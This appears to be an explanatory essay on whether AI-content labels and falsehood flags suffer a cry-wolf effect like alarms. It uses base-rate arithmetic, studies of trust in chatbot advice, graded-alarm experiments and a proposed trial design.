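The positive predictive value (PPV) of a content flag depends on the base rate, just as an alarm's does. But base rates online can change much faster. AI images can become ten times as common within a few years, while tornadoes and cardiac arrests do not. As AI images spread, an AI label becomes a more reliable sign of AI origin, but a less reliable sign of falsehood if most of the new images are harmless. Flags on a chatbot's claims become less reliable as chatbots make fewer mistakes.

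People probably also stop noticing AI labels they see repeatedly, as they do with alarms, since this can happen without false alarms or a duty to respond. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, compares AI labels to cookie banners, which many people now accept out of habit on every site. Readers could stop noticing AI labels even sooner, because a cookie banner requires a click and a label requires no action.

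Warnings that call for no action also have drawbacks in both settings. They take up minutes of a nurse's time. They barely affect a reader at first, but the reader may learn from them that labels rarely matter.

A good cross-check helped the volunteers in the experiments by Manzey's group, and it would help readers too, but few readers have one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content, and 17 of them found no clear evidence that people did better than chance. Accuracy was clearly above chance in all three results for voices and three of seven for images, but in only two of 24 for text.

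Asking other people may add false alarms. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether content is real. Members tended to call real content AI-made, increasingly so over time. Commenters who claimed first-hand knowledge of the subject argued that content was AI-made 35% of the time, compared with 53% for commenters overall, and so helped to correct false accusations. Such knowledge protects against false alarms much as a controller's view of the traffic does, but nobody has it for everything in a feed.

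People also have to care enough to check. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurred images for the digit 3 using an imperfect cue. A correct decision earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and each second look deducted two. Half the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue. When the cue often gave false alarms, the cancer group took second looks more often than any other group in the study, and the tissue group took them least often, although the points were the same. With only about 12 students in each group, the result is tentative, but it suggests that false alarms prompt checking only when the stakes feel high. For someone scrolling through a feed, the stakes probably feel closer to those of sorting tissue.

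### Feedback as the main difference

Operators usually find out when an alarm was false, but readers seldom find out when a content flag was wrong. This is probably the most important difference between alarms and flags, because people cannot lose trust over errors they never discover. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback affects trust in a chatbot's advice.

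In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic. Each student then received advice from an AI system on five of the questions. The advice was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advice on it was always wrong. Some students discussed each question with the chatbot, while others saw a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The researchers also randomly chose which students would learn the true answer after each question.

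| Form of advice | Students learned the true answers? | Accepted the last, wrong answer after four right ones | Accepted it after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the system's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students soon stopped following a system that was always wrong, much as in the cry-wolf effect. The hints are the closest match to a content flag because they gave a verdict without an argument. When an always-wrong hint contradicted their own answer, students who received feedback accepted it 29% of the time on the first question and 4% on the fourth.

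Feedback also did harm. After giving four correct answers, the chatbot persuaded two-thirds of the students who had received feedback to give up a correct answer they had been nearly sure of. A system's record helps people judge how often it is wrong, but not which answers are wrong. A mostly accurate flag may therefore mislead people most when it fails.

People can also sense that a system is unreliable and still follow it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one. Yet 89% accepted its answer to the last question, compared with 90% for the always-right chatbot. They had been unsure about that question, which made them easier to persuade.

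The experiments tested advice, not warnings, and used older models. A system that is always wrong is also much easier to see through than one that is wrong one time in ten. Even so, the results suggest that readers may not come to distrust content flags as long as they are unaware of the errors. That would prevent a cry-wolf effect, but it would also remove its benefit, which is that people learn to ignore unreliable warnings. Volunteers who ignored an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 were usually right to do so, whereas readers might go on believing an equally poor flag. A platform would see no fall in the flag's influence and might conclude that the flag was working well.

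Readers could still learn of errors second-hand, from a news story or a photographer's complaint. One widely reported mistake could then damage trust among people who had never seen a wrong flag themselves. Trust would fall faster this way than in the alarm experiments, and the loss would depend more on publicity than on the share of flags that are correct (the PPV).

### Changing a belief instead of taking an action

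A platform cannot require its users to believe a flag the way an airline can require its pilots to respond to every collision alert. The platform can only make some actions harder, such as sharing the flagged post.

Beliefs can also change by degrees, unlike a decision to brake or to call a pilot. Take a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a feed in which 5% of posts are AI-made. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by

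0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The flag raises the odds that the post is AI-generated from 1:19 to 16:19, or from a probability of 5% to 46%. A careful reader who was 95% confident that the post was human-made would now be unsure, which is a large change. The rule that people should respond to every alarm or to none applies to sharing the post but not to beliefs about it. A modest change in belief may be exactly what the flag justifies, so researchers should not automatically read it as weak compliance.

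This makes a cry-wolf effect harder to measure. A camera can record when a nurse enters a room, but researchers have to ask readers what they believe, and the answers depend on which questions they ask. For example, the warning banners would have looked more useful if Ibrahim and colleagues had asked only about trust in the flattering chatbot.

### People who object and people who adapt

A platform that wrongly labels someone's content as AI-generated is accusing that person, who can complain, whereas a false alarm on a patient monitor involves no accusation. Such complaints push the platform towards fewer false alarms and more misses.

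Platforms can let creators remove wrong labels. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube allows this for labels from its new internal detection system, but not for labels based on more reliable signals. Suppose the detector described above examines 10,000 posts, of which 500 are AI-made. It correctly labels 400 of them and wrongly labels 475 human-made posts. If creators remove 80% of the wrong labels and 25% of the correct ones, 95 wrong labels and 300 correct ones remain. The PPV rises from 0.46 to 0.76, but the number of AI-made posts without a label doubles from 100 to 200.

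Creators could instead add an explanation without removing the flag. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why they used it. The design would also show the detector's error rates and known weaknesses, which platforms rarely do. In tests with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators liked being able to describe their work precisely. Viewers used the explanations, but even when they approved of a disclosure, they did not always trust what the image depicted.

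Deceivers, unlike storms, can change their behaviour to avoid detection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI-made posts are deceptive and a platform labels 80% of both the deceptive and the harmless posts. Then 80 of the 800 labelled posts, or 10%, are deceptive. If most deceivers then remove the metadata used for labelling, the platform may label only 20 deceptive posts but still label 720 harmless ones. Under 3% of labelled posts are now deceptive, although the software has not changed. Criminals can evade browser warnings in a similar way, by moving a phishing site to a new address.

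### When misses become the larger risk

A detector's errors may be mostly false alarms in one feed and mostly misses in another. The table applies the same 80% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate to feeds with different shares of AI-made posts. NPV (negative predictive value) is the share of unflagged posts that are human-made.

| AI-made share | A feed with roughly this share | PPV | NPV | Human-made posts flagged, per 10,000 | AI-made posts not flagged, per 10,000 |
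|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hypothetical | 0.46 | 0.99 | 475 | 100 |
| 10% | Longer posts on Reddit or Substack | 0.64 | 0.98 | 450 | 200 |
| 21% | A new account on YouTube Shorts | 0.81 | 0.95 | 395 | 420 |
| 41% | Longer posts on LinkedIn | 0.92 | 0.87 | 295 | 820 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 0.94 | 0.83 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 59% | A new account on TikTok | 0.96 | 0.77 | 205 | 1,180 |

When 5% of posts are AI-made, a flag is wrong more often than not, and a post without a flag is almost certainly human-made. At 50%, a reader can nearly always believe a flag, but about one in six unflagged posts is AI-made. Misses outnumber false alarms once the share of AI-made posts passes 20%. Above about 35%, a reader is more likely to be wrong in trusting an unflagged post than in believing a flag.

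The figures for real feeds are only rough guides. Those for written posts come from 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, which reports what the detection company Pangram found through its own browser extension. The video figures come from *The TikTok AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. According to Net Influencer's *AI Slop Accounts for 59 Percent of TikToks Shown to New Users*, Kapwing looked at the first 500 videos shown to a single new account on each platform, so people who have used an app for years may see a very different mix. Kapwing's definition of "slop" also included low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices.

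Platforms probably miss more AI content than this detector does. In the audit by Rijsbosch's group, only 33% of deepfakes had a label. If platforms caught that share of AI content, the NPV at a base rate of 50% would be 0.59.

A platform could respond by lowering the detector's threshold. In the standard signal-detection model, this could raise a detector's hit rate from 80% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. If half of all posts are AI-generated, the share of unflagged posts that are human-made (NPV) rises from 0.83 to 0.94, while the share of flagged posts that are AI-generated (PPV) falls from 0.94 to 0.83. Per 10,000 posts, the detector misses 250 AI-generated posts instead of 1,000, but falsely flags 1,000 human-made posts instead of 250. The change could benefit readers and still lead photographers to protest against the false flags.

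Telling readers that a missing flag means little may not be enough. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the implied truth effect persists even after people hear how the labelling works. Even perfect AI labels would leave most misinformation unlabelled. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a European sample in which AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 7% or less on Facebook, X and Instagram.

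### The case for warning

Martel and Rand found that correct flags reduce belief in false headlines, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. A wrong flag usually causes only some misplaced doubt, whereas believing a false claim about a medicine may do much more harm. By the response rule for alarms, a reader should therefore take some flags seriously even if they are often wrong. Without flags, readers would have to rely on their own judgement, and they are often no better than chance at recognising AI content.

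Supporters of AI labels can also point to their scale. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that, despite many gaps, labels already give users a great deal of information about AI content and make it possible to filter that content. Filtering helps people who want to see less of it, whether or not the labels change what they believe.

Irfan accepts that people will tune out frequent labels, but insists that "labeling fatigue is not an argument against transparency". He wants regulators to make platforms test their labels and publish the results. These would include the share of users who can correctly explain what a label means and the false reassurance rate, which is how often labels lead people to a wrong conclusion, such as that unlabelled content is genuine. Platforms could then fix a failing label instead of abandoning it.

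### The case against warning

The best case against warning is that flags can do harm even while people still trust them, so it does not depend on a cry-wolf effect. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made British adults consider an article less accurate, although AI origin alone does not make an article wrong. Deceivers can often avoid labels, so much of the harm falls on honest people.

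Advertisers make a narrower objection. According to MediaPost's *IAB* (2026), the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, reports that AI labels cut click rates on advertisements by a third. The IAB considers this drop justified where AI could mislead consumers. Elsewhere, it argues, a label "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers". The IAB has an obvious interest in the matter, and people who don't click on an advertisement don't necessarily lose anything. But its distinction is sound and resembles the one hospitals draw between valid alarms and actionable ones.

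Mark Zuckerberg's objection to fact-checking was about trust. If half the public thinks fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly, each new flag may strengthen that suspicion, even when the verdict is correct. A higher PPV (the share of flags that are correct) would not solve this, because the complaint is about which posts fact-checkers examine.

Most of the evidence in favour of warnings comes from flags on particular false claims, and most of the evidence against them comes from AI labels on all kinds of content. Unlike a falsehood flag, an AI label doesn't show readers what to doubt, so the case against warnings is much stronger for labels on all AI content than for fact-checks. Whether either kind of warning helps overall depends heavily on how much people trust content without one, which few platforms measure.

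### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how likely the danger is. For example, it might show yellow, between green and red, when the evidence is weak. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Volunteers tracked a moving target while watching a numerical display for a signal, and an automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The monitor could improve performance on both tasks. The likelihood information could help volunteers divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily require more of it. But the experiment had only four participants.

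In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk used the simulated chemical plant from the alarm experiments, but participants could not check the alerts. Each of the 44 students had one of three equally sensitive systems. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which about 29 were true, but one system had a single alert level, another had two and the third had three. The last two columns are estimates that assume students chose at random among alerts of the same colour.

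| Alerts (PPV) | Alerts answered | True alerts answered, of about 29 | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0.43) | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Red (0.88), yellow (0.29) | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 17 | 11 |
| Red (0.88), amber (0.50), yellow (0.18) | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

Grading the alerts reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce misses. The cry-wolf effect shifted to the yellow alerts, which students mostly ignored. That is the right place for it because yellow alerts were the least likely to be true, though some were true.

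Students with the three alert levels treated yellow almost like green, in effect turning the system into a simple alarm with a higher threshold. A later experiment with 60 students therefore added an alarm of that kind, with a PPV of 0.69. Although this alarm missed more faults than any other system, students using it missed the fewest because they answered nearly every alert. People can therefore miss fewer faults with an alarm they believe than with a more sensitive one they often ignore.

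Other results are mixed. Wiczorek and colleagues cite several studies, including *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), as evidence that graded alarms help people answer more true alerts and fewer false ones. Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit for pilots, but their alerts showed how close another aircraft was rather than how likely a conflict was. In another experiment, where students could check each container, those with a two-colour alarm checked 92% of yellow alerts but 37% of red ones. They made no more mistakes than students with a simple alarm and got more of their other work done.

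A platform might label a post "AI-generated" when the evidence is strong and "possibly AI-generated" when it is weak. Suppose the strong label catches 50% of AI-made posts and wrongly marks 0.5% of human-made ones, and the weak label covers every other post the original detector would flag.

| AI-made share of the feed | PPV of "AI-generated" | PPV of "possibly AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.26 |
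| 50% | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The weak label would be wrong about three times in four in the first feed and one time in eight in the second. A platform would have to adjust its thresholds or wording as the share of AI content changed. Otherwise, "possibly" would mean different things in different feeds.

Readers may also get less from graded flags than the students got from graded alarms, because the students knew the PPV of each colour before they began. Readers have to guess what "possibly" means, and some may think it was added only for legal protection. They could also assume that posts without a "possibly" label are genuine. These problems make a single label with a high threshold a serious alternative, even though it misses more, as long as people are not too reassured by its absence.

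### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether wrong flags weaken later, correct ones, an experiment has to show people flags repeatedly, vary the flags' accuracy, and give feedback to only some participants. Earlier studies have done parts of this. Jones and colleagues varied accuracy and feedback, but over only five questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which half the respondents learn that a platform's AI labels can be wrong before everyone judges the same four posts. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) shows that a large trial is feasible, since it randomly assigned 4,927 people to different designs, including one that highlighted uncertain passages.

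Participants could use a mock news feed for ten days, with 40 posts a day, ten of them flagged as false. Depending on the group, nine, seven or five of the ten flags would be correct. Half of each group would learn after every post whether it was true. On the eleventh day, everyone would judge the same new posts without feedback. Each participant would see flags on a random half of the false posts and on no true posts. The difference in belief between flagged and unflagged false posts would measure the flags' influence.

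Two more groups would use the feed without flags for the first ten days. One would first see flags on the eleventh day, which would show how much influence flags have before people get used to them. The other would never see flags, which would show whether flagging some items makes unflagged falsehoods more believable.

When the PPV changes, the number of flags, the NPV and the share of false posts cannot all stay the same. If three of the 30 unflagged posts are false each day, the NPV is 0.9, but the feed contains 12 false posts when nine flags are correct and eight when five are. Holding the NPV constant seems the better choice, because a change in misses could itself affect trust. The researchers would then need to check whether the different shares of false posts had made some groups more suspicious in general.

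The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result on the eleventh day | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Flags have less influence after many errors, but only among people who had feedback | A cry-wolf effect that depends on learning of the errors |
| Flags have less influence after many errors, with or without feedback | A cry-wolf effect in which people notice errors for themselves |
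| Flags have less influence in every group that saw them earlier, whatever their accuracy | Habituation |
| Flags that were wrong half the time keep their full influence without feedback | Over-reliance |
| People who see flags believe unflagged falsehoods more than people who never do | An implied truth effect |

Suppose a trusted flag lowers belief in a false post by ten percentage points, and the researchers want to detect whether that effect shrinks to five points. If each person gives a yes-or-no judgment on ten flagged and ten unflagged false posts, each group needs about 310 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The eight groups would need about 2,500 people. The actual study would need more, because people and posts vary and some participants would drop out.

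The researchers should also record how long people look at each flag, whether they open its explanation and whether they share the post. If people paid less attention to the flags but believed them as much as before, that would mean they still recognised them at a glance. Steady attention with less belief would mean that people were still reading the flags but no longer accepting them. To repeat the experiment with AI labels, the researchers would need to ask separately whether AI made the image and whether the claim is true, since a reader may believe the label and still misjudge the claim.
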